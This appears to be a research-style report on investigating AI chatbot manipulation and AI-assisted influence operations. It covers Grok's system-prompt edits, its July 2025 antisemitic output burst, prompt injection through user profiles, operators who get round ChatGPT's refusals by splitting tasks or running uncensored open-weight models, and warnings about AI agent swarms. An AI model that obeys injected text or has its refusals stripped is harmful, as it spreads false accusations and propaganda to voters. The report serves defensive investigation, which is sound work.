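A few flagged replies can be enough to suggest a burst. @GrokSet has about 2.2 Grok replies per conversation, so 400 conversations contain roughly 900 replies. At the normal rate of 0.09 percent, Detoxify should flag about 0.8 of them. If flags occur independently, four or more would appear by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 samples of this size. But flags often cluster in one long argument, so the investigator should check that they come from different conversations.

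The questions people ask can change too. Once a shocking reply goes viral, thousands of users may try to provoke another. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok rarely gave toxic replies unprompted. Most followed an abusive message or a request to play a character. The investigator should therefore compare replies to similar messages from both periods. A rise in toxic replies to neutral questions points to a change in the system, while a rise only in toxic replies to hostile messages may mean more people are baiting it.

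It also helps to check which version of the chatbot produced a screenshot, because users can choose modes designed to give offensive or conspiratorial answers. According to Fortune (2025), Grok has an "Unhinged Mode" that xAI describes as intended to be offensive. 404 Media found that Grok's website exposed the prompts for several characters, including one that told the model to be a "crazy conspiracist".

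Measures of toxicity can miss some political bursts. The "white genocide" replies of May 2025, for example, were mostly off-topic and misleading, not abusive. A better measure is the share of replies that mention South Africa when nothing else in the conversation does, which should normally be close to zero. *Asking Grok* (2026) has a suitable sample of 169,137 exchanges from March 7 to May 28, 2025, or about 85 an hour. A six-hour burst would include about 500 of them, or fewer if X or the users had deleted any posts, because the researchers excluded incomplete exchanges.

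### May 2025: an unauthorised edit

A similar incident preceded the one in May. In February 2025, some users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and saw, in the reasoning it displayed before answering, an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change, Musk was not involved, and xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out.

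On May 14, Grok started answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. There is no evidence of organised killings of white farmers in the country. One user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported salary was correct, and Grok's reply did not mention baseball. Grok would apologise for going off topic and then return to South Africa. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern.

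The replies stopped after several hours, and somebody deleted many of them. Late the next day, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that two computer scientists had already suggested to 404 Media that the system prompt was the cause, because editing it is a fast way to change a chatbot's output if you don't care about side effects.

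The exact wording of the edit is uncertain. When the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci asked about it, Grok supplied what it described as the altered prompt, but Platformer warns that chatbots can invent such things. If an investigator asks for the prompt repeatedly in new conversations and the same unusual wording keeps coming back, it is more likely to be real, though only the operator's records can prove it. In February, xAI confirmed a change that Grok had disclosed in its displayed reasoning.

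A Grok reply also cast doubt on whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the edit, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". But The Decoder dates the reply to May 15, a day after the burst, so the edit could have caused it only if parts of the edited prompt were still in place.

There were good reasons to doubt that xAI had told the whole story. It did not name the person responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved. This was the second time in three months that xAI had blamed an employee for a change that suited its owner's views. Musk had often promoted claims about the persecution of white South Africans, and the Trump administration had just admitted a group of them as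 refugees. None of this shows that Musk ordered the edit. The incident meets the definition of a manipulated model regardless of who made the edit, because someone deliberately changed the answers without telling users.

### July 2025: sixteen hours of old instructions

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's published prompt, instructing it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. According to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a separate update to the code around Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 restored outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts.

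The next day, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg mocked children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. In its replies, Grok linked the surname to "anti-white" activism, recommended Hitler to deal with the problem, and called itself "MechaHitler". TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk* reports that other replies described how to break into the home of the political commentator Will Stancil and assault him. Grok also insulted Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and eWeek reports that a Turkish court ordered restrictions on access to Grok's content.

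Users were posting screenshots, so no special audit was needed to find this burst. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time on July 8, sixteen hours after the update, Grok's account called the earlier posts an "unacceptable error". An hour later, it announced that the offensive posts were being removed. xAI paused Grok's text replies that evening.

xAI and Musk gave three explanations. On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later apologised and blamed the old instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes their effect: they led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI insisted that the underlying language model was not at fault. But Maginative quotes a post by Musk from July 12 saying he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, and that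 there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

These explanations can all be partly true. A model that has learned from extremist text can reproduce it, an instruction to mirror users makes that more likely, and a hostile user gives it hostile text to mirror. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models train on unfiltered online data and do not precisely understand their system prompts. The timing fits xAI's claim that the code update triggered the burst, but it does not show that the update would have had this effect without the published line about political incorrectness.

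The Decoder calls xAI's account "a flimsy excuse". Musk had spent weeks promising to make Grok less "woke", and in June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. Many of the replies were false. In the prompt it introduced after the incident, xAI still encouraged politically incorrect claims but now asked for empirical evidence.

If xAI's account is right, a bad software update caused the July incident, not deliberate manipulation. The published line was deliberate, but anyone could read it. An investigator would still want to know how much each change contributed to the toxic answers.

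### Replaying the old prompts

The most convincing way to test a suspected prompt is to run the same model with and without it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper tested Grok this way with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters accessed Grok through the developer interface and gave it the system prompts xAI had used on X at different times.

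With the May 16 prompt, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that data "suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents". The July 11 prompt moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions compared with the earlier version, especially on government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version for businesses that ran without these prompts gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

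This is strong evidence that short edits to a prompt can shift a model's political answers without retraining. Each version got the same questions, so a change in what users were asking cannot explain the difference. But the test could cover only the prompts the newspaper had, and the instructions that xAI blames for the toxic answers in July came from code outside the published prompt.

To separate the causes, xAI could replay the troll's posts under four conditions: with neither change, with the published line alone, with the old instructions alone, and with both. If only the last condition produced praise of Hitler, neither change alone would explain it. xAI would need to run each condition many times on the July 8 version of the model, because later versions may respond differently to the same prompts.

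A replay may also fail to reproduce the old behaviour because the operator has changed something else. The Decoder reports that in April 2025, after xAI removed the February instruction, Grok still gave softer answers about Musk and Trump than it had before. Additional fine-tuning could explain the softer answers, but it would not appear in a published prompt.

### When outsiders supply the instructions

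Users can steer a public chatbot without access to its prompt. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Less than 24 hours later, users had baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, according to NPR's report as carried by the Alabama public radio station WBHM. They did not need anyone at Microsoft to change anything. People who saw only the resulting posts might not have known how users had provoked them.

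Prompt injection is a more indirect method, in which an attacker hides instructions in a post, profile or web page. When someone asks a question, the software adds that text to the model's input. The answer appears under the chatbot's name, and the person who asked may never see the planted text.

In August 2026, users of X put inflammatory text in their profiles and got Grok to repeat it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the replies falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and called for his assassination. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), which summarises a report by Futurism, adds that Grok gave prompt injection as the cause when users asked for an explanation. The match between the replies and the profile text is better evidence than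 Grok's explanation, which is weak because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without access to its own logs.

The same trick could make a chatbot accuse a candidate. To test for it, the investigator asks the same question from an account with the suspicious profile and from one with an empty profile. If only the first account gets the accusation, the profile is the likely source. A screenshot of the reply is not enough for this test, so the investigator should save the whole thread and the profiles of everyone in it.

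Manipulation can also produce praise. After Grok gave a run of absurdly flattering replies about Musk, he said it had been manipulated by "adversarial prompting", according to PC Gamer. Most toxicity classifiers would give flattery a low score, but in an election, flattering a candidate could help them as much as insulting their rival.

Bad inputs do not always come from an attacker. Shortly after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the model sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when people asked for its surname. The programmer Simon Willison quotes xAI's explanation: Grok had no surname, searched the web for one and found jokes about the earlier incident with the previous model.

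### Counts and links to elections

There is no reliable count of the toxic replies in either the May or the July burst, or of how many people viewed them. X deleted many of the replies, and journalists collected striking examples rather than random samples. The 366 replies in @GrokSet come from the whole seven-month period, and many of them involve ordinary swearing.

Only one Grok incident in the table is known to be directly linked to an election. In August 2024, five US states asked Musk to fix the chatbot after it shared misinformation about the coming presidential election, according to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024). Nobody reported any tampering.

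| Date | Suspected cause | How long it lasted | Known link to an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Ordinary errors; no tampering reported | Not established | Yes, the US presidential election |
| February 2025 | Prompt edit protecting Musk and Trump | Not established | None |
| May 2025 | Prompt edit about South Africa | Several hours | None |
| July 2025 | Old instructions, perhaps combined with a new prompt | 16 hours | None |
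| August 2026 | Text in users' profiles | Not established | None |

The other incidents still matter for elections because people ask Grok about politics. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand of 1.6 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X, most of them about politics. In one conversation in @GrokSet, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates to choose, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". A secret edit to Grok's prompt could change thousands of such answers at once.

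Grok's sexualised images did serious harm, but they are a different kind of case because users asked for them, misusing a working product. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok alter photographs to undress people, including children, and Masnick and Bode (2026) describe the arrests and lawsuits that followed. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform. Two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies that November, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Even an exact count of the images would not show how many voters received a toxic or misleading answer.

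### How quickly the repairs worked

Restoring an earlier prompt is the fastest repair. In May, the off-topic replies ended within hours. In July, xAI stopped the text replies after 16 hours and removed the line about political incorrectness the same night. The Decoder found that for a while Grok answered only with images or not at all, and that some of the offensive posts were still online. Restoring a prompt fixes only new answers, so someone still has to find and delete the old ones. The operator should save copies first so that investigators can count them.

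On July 15, a week after the burst, xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. The Decoder's account does not mention a second burst, which makes it less likely that this instruction was enough to cause the first.

After the May incident, in which someone bypassed its review process, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. Review can prevent this only if the software blocks any prompt that a second person has not approved. It also has to cover any code that adds text to the prompt, because xAI attributed the July fault to such code. Before approving a change, reviewers should test it on neutral political questions and deliberately hostile posts.

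xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This helped journalists: The Verge reported the new line about political incorrectness on July 7, the day before the worst posts. But publication did not prevent the burst, and the public prompt did not reveal the old instructions in the surrounding code. A more useful record would contain the complete text sent to the model, with users' private details removed.

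Output filters can stop a toxic reply whatever its cause. In July, xAI announced that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts on X, but did not explain how. Such filters have the same weaknesses as the classifiers used to count toxicity, so they catch slurs better than politely worded false accusations. In the August 2026 incident, a year later, Grok still published a serious accusation and a call for violence.

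Prompt injection is harder to repair than a bad system prompt because there may be no earlier version to restore. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* describes a different attack that still worked in August 2026, although researchers had told xAI about it in June. According to the article, developers cannot fix the root cause and can only add guardrails. A simple guardrail against the profile attack would be to leave profiles out of the model's input unless the question is about them.

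The last of xAI's promises in May was a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Regular automated tests would help it. Suppose the team uses them to ask the live chatbot 100 neutral questions every hour, and a fault affects 1 percent of answers. The chance of seeing no bad answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, after one hour and less than 1 percent after five. If the fault affects 10 percent of answers, the first hour's test is almost certain to catch it. Both 2025 changes that xAI described took effect at night in California, so someone on the night shift needs the authority to restore the old prompt.

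## Identifying influence operations that use AI models

Propagandists can misuse a working AI model by publishing its text under false names. An investigator may then find nothing wrong with the model's data, weights or instructions, and has to connect the text with the people who ordered it.

### How operators get a model to help

Commercial chatbots refuse some requests for propaganda, so operators ask them for parts of the work that look harmless. A request to translate an article or shorten a comment does not reveal that a fake account will post the result.

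OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user whom OpenAI connects to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. The plan included complaints from invented foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, so the refusal probably made little difference.

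A model can also refuse one part of an operation and help with another. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for a group of China-based users, but it wrote comments for them blaming data centres for high electricity bills, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Any American might hold that opinion, but these comments were deceptive because the accounts that posted them pretended to be American.

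Operators can avoid refusals by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers. Refusals come from fine-tuning, so someone who has the weights can weaken the refusals with more fine-tuning or by editing the weights. Many people share the results online as "uncensored" models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) draws on 8,608 repositories of models with altered safety behaviour and tests 20 of these models on unsafe prompts, including requests for election disinformation. Unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent of the prompts on average, and the modified ones with far more. Uncensored models differ from manipulated models in that their users know about the change.

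### CopyCop's private models

*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes a Russian network that very probably runs its own AI models. CopyCop is another name for Storm-1516, the group that researchers connected to the false video about James Talarico. Recorded Future counted more than 300 websites the network had set up by September 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets. It believes John Mark Dougan, who spoke in Moscow about changing "worldwide AI", very likely operates them with support from Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU helps pay for Dougan's AI servers.

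Some of the evidence came from careless editing. In February 2025, an article on one fake American news site still contained chatbot text giving January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. Elsewhere, the site had published a model's request to the operator for clearer instructions. Dougan also told the Moscow meeting that he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune an uncensored version of Meta's Llama. A later French television interview showed a script on his computer for running models locally.

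Recorded Future infers that the network was probably using one of two uncensored versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. This is less certain than the claim that the network hosted its model privately. Meta lists the knowledge cutoff for Llama 3 8B as March 2023, not January, although models often get their own cutoff dates wrong. Removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions, which may be why so much stray text reached the sites.

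Recorded Future documented the network's attempts to influence the French and US elections of 2024 and the German election of February 2025. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, one of the network's sites put a real journalist's name on an article that falsely linked President Maia Sandu to the theft of American aid money.

Most of the AI-written articles seem to be filler that makes the sites look like working newsrooms. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the CopyCop network's invented stories or attracted mentions on social media. The other 29 published rewritten versions of ordinary news. Recorded Future found high engagement for the network's targeted stories, which rely on deepfakes, forged documents and sympathetic influencers.

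### OpenAI's 2026 cases

OpenAI can describe an operation in more detail when the operators use ChatGPT. The company's February report covers Rybar, a Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. People connected with Rybar used ChatGPT to write and translate posts. Some posts appeared under the Rybar name and others on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to it, so readers could mistake one writer for several independent people.

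One Rybar user also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The user asked about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon. The most ambitious project in these plans had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the plans.

The user who asked about Takaichi mainly used ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to one report, 300 operators worked in a single province. Others described more than 100 tactics against dissidents and foreign critics, from mass posting to forging American court documents. The reports also mentioned experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on local computers. OpenAI could not confirm all of these claims, but it found real posts with an unusual hashtag named in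 one of the reports. ChatGPT does not seem to have written those posts.

OpenAI's June report covers two groups that probably worked from China. The first, which wrote the data centre comments, was likely part of a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. It posted the comments on X with links to genuine news stories. The second produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy, and told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping.

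In August, OpenAI exposed a fake research institute that called itself the International Burke Institute and claimed to be in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's articles, but not to write the articles themselves. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website credited to experts and found that the site had copied 34 of them from elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

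In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Russians appear to have controlled a research organisation in Latin America through an invented leader named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the organisation's local employees did not know they were working for Russians and wrote much of its material themselves. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, but also to create fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings.

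*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one recording that appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles, mainly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without staff review. The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four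 of the invented journalists.

Of these operations, only Rybar's has a known link to particular elections, and in that case OpenAI saw only plans. The Russian front in Latin America tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia, but no public evidence connects it to a particular vote.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts and communities where it began. Ben Nimmo devised it in 2020 and later joined OpenAI as an investigator.

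An operation in Category 1 stays in one community on one platform. In Category 2, it reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms. In Category 3, it reaches several communities on several platforms. In Category 4, mainstream media have carried its material, and in Category 5, a prominent person, such as a politician, has amplified it. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, an operation reaches Category 6 when it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence.

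Rybar's material spread on X and Telegram in several languages, which is enough for Category 3. OpenAI placed the operation at the top of that category because it did not see mainstream news outlets amplify the content.

The Russian operation in Latin America was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes the hoax that seems to have led to that rating. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools to request events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish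 member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

| Operation and month of OpenAI's report | Evidence about its audience | OpenAI's rating | Known link to an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybar, Russia (February) | From 57 to more than 150,000 views for posts from one batch | Top of Category 3 | Plans for Africa; no sign that anyone carried them out |
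| Chinese "cyber special operations" (February) | Over 300 shares or comments for fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts, by the operators' own count | None given | None |
| Two China-linked groups (June) | Little or no visible engagement for most posts | Category 1 | None |
| International Burke Institute, Russia (August) | Few views for typical posts; 10,000–20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels | Low Category 3 | None |
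| Front organisation in Latin America, Russia (October) | News coverage, fact-checks and official denials; no total | Category 5 | None |
| Invented journalists, Iran (October) | Nearly 100 articles, one outlet with almost 2 million Facebook followers; few reactions to comments | Category 4 for articles, Category 2 for comments | None |

An operation's category does not show how many people it reached. Another operation in OpenAI's February report defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions. It still ranked at the low end of Category 4, above Rybar, because Argentine news sites carried some of its articles, though a single Rybar post may well have had more readers than the whole Argentine campaign.

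An official denial is also not a reliable sign that a story has reached many people. Johnson says that authorities tend to deny a story when it has become so big that they must respond. But a government might deny a rumour about the water supply when few people have heard it, because even a small panic could do harm.

OpenAI concluded from 30 operations that operations that place material in real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. This is plausible because an outlet already has readers. But if OpenAI measures reach with the Breakout Scale, its reasoning is partly circular, because the scale gives a higher category to anything that mainstream media carry.

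For the same reason, higher ratings do not prove that AI has made propaganda more effective. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first such report, in 2024, scored above Category 2. The high scores in 2026 came from using fake experts, unsuspecting employees and articles in real publications, which all predate chatbots. OpenAI wrote that the two October operations closely resembled those "of the pre-AI age".

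### One batch, very different audiences

In the Rybar case, a user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the account's following probably mattered more than AI having written the text.

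The numbers fit that explanation fairly well. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its post received about 2,600 times as many views. Follower count accounts for most of the difference, though the larger account's post also got three to four times as many views per follower. The post may have been more interesting, or X may have recommended it to more people. The six posts had different wording, so they are not a controlled experiment. A better test would compare the same text on many accounts.

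The Chinese operation posted far more but received little engagement. By its own count, fewer than 0.3 percent of 50,000 posts on Western platforms received more than 300 shares or comments. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found from the campaign against Takaichi had four views at most. Some evidence was probably already gone, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

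An investigator should therefore look first at who posted a claim, not at how many posts repeat it.

### Warnings about AI swarms

In all these cases, people still did much of the work, including typing prompts, running accounts and writing reports to their managers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that swarms of AI agents could run operations with far fewer people. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading replies and posting an answer, with little supervision. In a swarm, many agents with different invented identities would work together towards one goal and change their approach as people respond.

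A swarm of AI agents could be more convincing than an ordinary network of fake accounts, and harder to find. Fake accounts often repeat the same text. Recorded Future, for example, found two influencers sharing an article with the same script within 20 minutes of each other. Agents could each use their own words, disagree over details and answer real people. A voter might see dozens of apparently independent neighbours come to share an opinion and conclude that most of the town held it.

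Schroeder, Cha and colleagues separate documented trends from projections and note that growing public scepticism towards unverified content could limit the damage. In an October 2026 paper on Africa, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale.

Some operators have automated parts of the work, though none of the examples here is a swarm that imitates a public. The group behind the data centre comments asked ChatGPT for code to log in to social media accounts and manage their interactions. A scam network in Cambodia combined human staff with a chatbot that posed as a dating agency's receptionist. In the United States, an investigator found that a news site called The Wire by Acutus used an automated system to draft articles and send bots posing as reporters, under false names,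 to interview real people. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports on the site and its political connections.

A swarm that ran on private servers would leave no prompts with an AI company, so the lack of evidence is not strong proof that swarms do not exist. Accounts that post around the clock and answer within seconds would suggest automation, but a team working in shifts or a simple program could produce a similar pattern. Server records or the software that controls the agents would be much better evidence.

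### What investigators can see

Only an AI company can see its users' prompts, the documents they uploaded and when they generated each text. In the campaign to defend Rudnev, a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on October 26, 2025, and it appeared online under a journalist's name the next day. A long exact match between a chatbot's output and a later publication shows that the user had the text first, whereas an outsider who finds two copies online may not know which came first.

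Prompts can also connect posts and articles that look unrelated. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes an operation that posted short English comments on X and placed long Spanish articles on Latin American news sites. Nimmo told reporters that OpenAI could not have connected the comments to the articles without seeing how the operators used its models.

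Social media companies hold login records and can publish some details about who runs a page. Facebook showed that people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan managed pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. A supposed Kenyan news page was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that somebody bought an old page and renamed it.

Anyone can check an author's identity. The name Dr Manuel Godsin appeared on 53 articles, many of them on African news sites, and Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no sign of him in the university library or Norway's research database, and a photograph published as Godsin's also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

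The style of a text is weaker evidence. Readers associate em dashes with chatbots, so some operators asked for text without them. On one Ghanaian website, someone removed the dashes from an article ChatGPT wrote and left a garbled sentence. Clumsy translation can be more revealing. The Burke Institute called Germany's former governing parties the "Svetofor coalition", using a Russian word for traffic light that an English or German writer would be very unlikely to choose. But a clue like this can only suggest what language the writer used, not who employed them, and honest writers also use chatbots and translation software.

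Investigators can rarely tell from prompts who is paying for an operation. The Russian users in the October case asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations, far more than about any other Russian organisation. This suggests a connection, but OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a particular organisation or agency. It could not identify the Iranian operators either, and thought they might be a commercial firm working for a client.

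Internal reports need similar care, because operators write them to impress their superiors. The Russians took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Each claim needs outside confirmation, such as a matching post or a news report from the right date.

When operators host a model privately, AI companies can't see their prompts, drafts or internal reports. With CopyCop, investigators had to work from public evidence: stray model text, websites registered in batches, shared servers and the accounts that promoted each story. Investigators can still identify a network this way, but they can rarely tell how many people wrote the prompts or what those people tried without success. If CopyCop's operators had removed the stray text, Recorded Future would have known much less about their model.

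OpenAI's cases are therefore a biased sample, because they include only operators who used ChatGPT and got caught. Some revealed their operations by using ChatGPT for office work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and "it helped get them caught".

### OpenAI's interest in its own reports

OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people read these reports, which show it catching foreign propagandists and often describe its product as a minor tool in operations with small audiences. Both may be true, but outsiders cannot inspect the banned accounts or see which cases OpenAI chose not to publish. In 2024, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into the company's latest report.

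The June report warrants the most caution because the operators were attacking OpenAI's own business. Some accounts falsely claimed that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Others opposed data centres, which OpenAI needs to run its models. OpenAI devoted a whole report to this Category 1 activity and called data centres a foundation of US technological leadership. It acknowledged that Americans were having a legitimate debate and that the operation does not appear to have changed public opinion. A politician could use the report to dismiss local opponents of a data centre as Chinese propagandists, although nothing in it supports that.

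Other researchers can check the parts of OpenAI's findings that rest on public material, and several have. The Council on Foreign Relations asked its own experts about the Burke Institute, and NBC News counted the Middle East Monitor articles. Independent researchers could also check how much the operators relied on ChatGPT if OpenAI gave them access to redacted prompts.

### Bans and returning operators

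OpenAI usually responds by banning the accounts and sharing what it has learned with other companies and sometimes with the authorities. It also receives information from other companies. For example, it started investigating the Godsin articles after a tip from Meta, which removed the operation's Facebook pages.

Operators whose accounts are banned can open new ones. OpenAI, like X or Facebook, blocks some countries or users that break its rules, but the Russian, Chinese and Iranian users in these cases all used VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from.

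Banning an influence operation may change little, as the Iranian operation STORM-2035 shows. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes how the operators used OpenAI's models to generate articles and comments about the US and UK elections, which appeared on five websites and more than a dozen fake X accounts. Microsoft had already exposed some of the websites, and Meta confirmed that an Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network after OpenAI shared its findings. OpenAI first banned the operators in August 2024, and its *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that it had banned them again by June 2025. They were still writing prompts in Persian and posting batches of short English and Spanish comments, now about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics.

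Operators can also move to another company's model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the actor behind an operation it had disrupted in 2024 was also behind one that Anthropic had disrupted in 2025. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published detailed findings. Sharing text samples, website addresses and account names gives companies a better chance of recognising an operator who returns under a new name.

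Repeated removals can shrink an influence operation's audience even when they do not end the operation. The FBI seized web domains belonging to IUVM, a pro-Iranian propaganda outlet, and social media companies repeatedly took down its accounts. In May 2024, OpenAI found that the outlet was still publishing and was using articles written by ChatGPT. Its three remaining social media accounts had 10, 76 and 274 followers.

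## Estimating how many people were reached

Anyone can look up a public account's follower count, but a chatbot's answers are private. An investigator outside the company therefore has to estimate how many people received a planted claim from it:

people reached = people who ask the chatbot about the election × share whose question touches the planted claim × probability that the answer repeats it

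Surveys can supply the first term and audits the third. There is very little public evidence on the second.

### How many people ask

The best figure for the 2026 US midterms comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8 percent were using chatbots for information about the elections, although about half of adults use chatbots.

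The local news article *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 11 percent of adults under 50 and 4 percent of those 50 and older used chatbots this way. Of these users, 76 percent asked about candidates' positions, 71 percent checked something they had heard or read, and 65 percent asked about candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate, and the same share asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. The figures for what users asked come from only 427 people and have a margin of error of 5.7 points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

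The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 8 percent is about 21.6 million people. The survey's overall margin of error of 1.5 points applies to shares near 50 percent. For a share near 8 percent, the margin is about 0.8 points, which gives a range of 19.4 to 23.8 million.

That range covers only sampling error. People may forget a quick question they typed weeks earlier, and the survey ended 16 days before the vote, so it missed any late increase in questions. The cumulative response rate was 3 percent, counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later left it. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not necessarily for differences in how people use chatbots.

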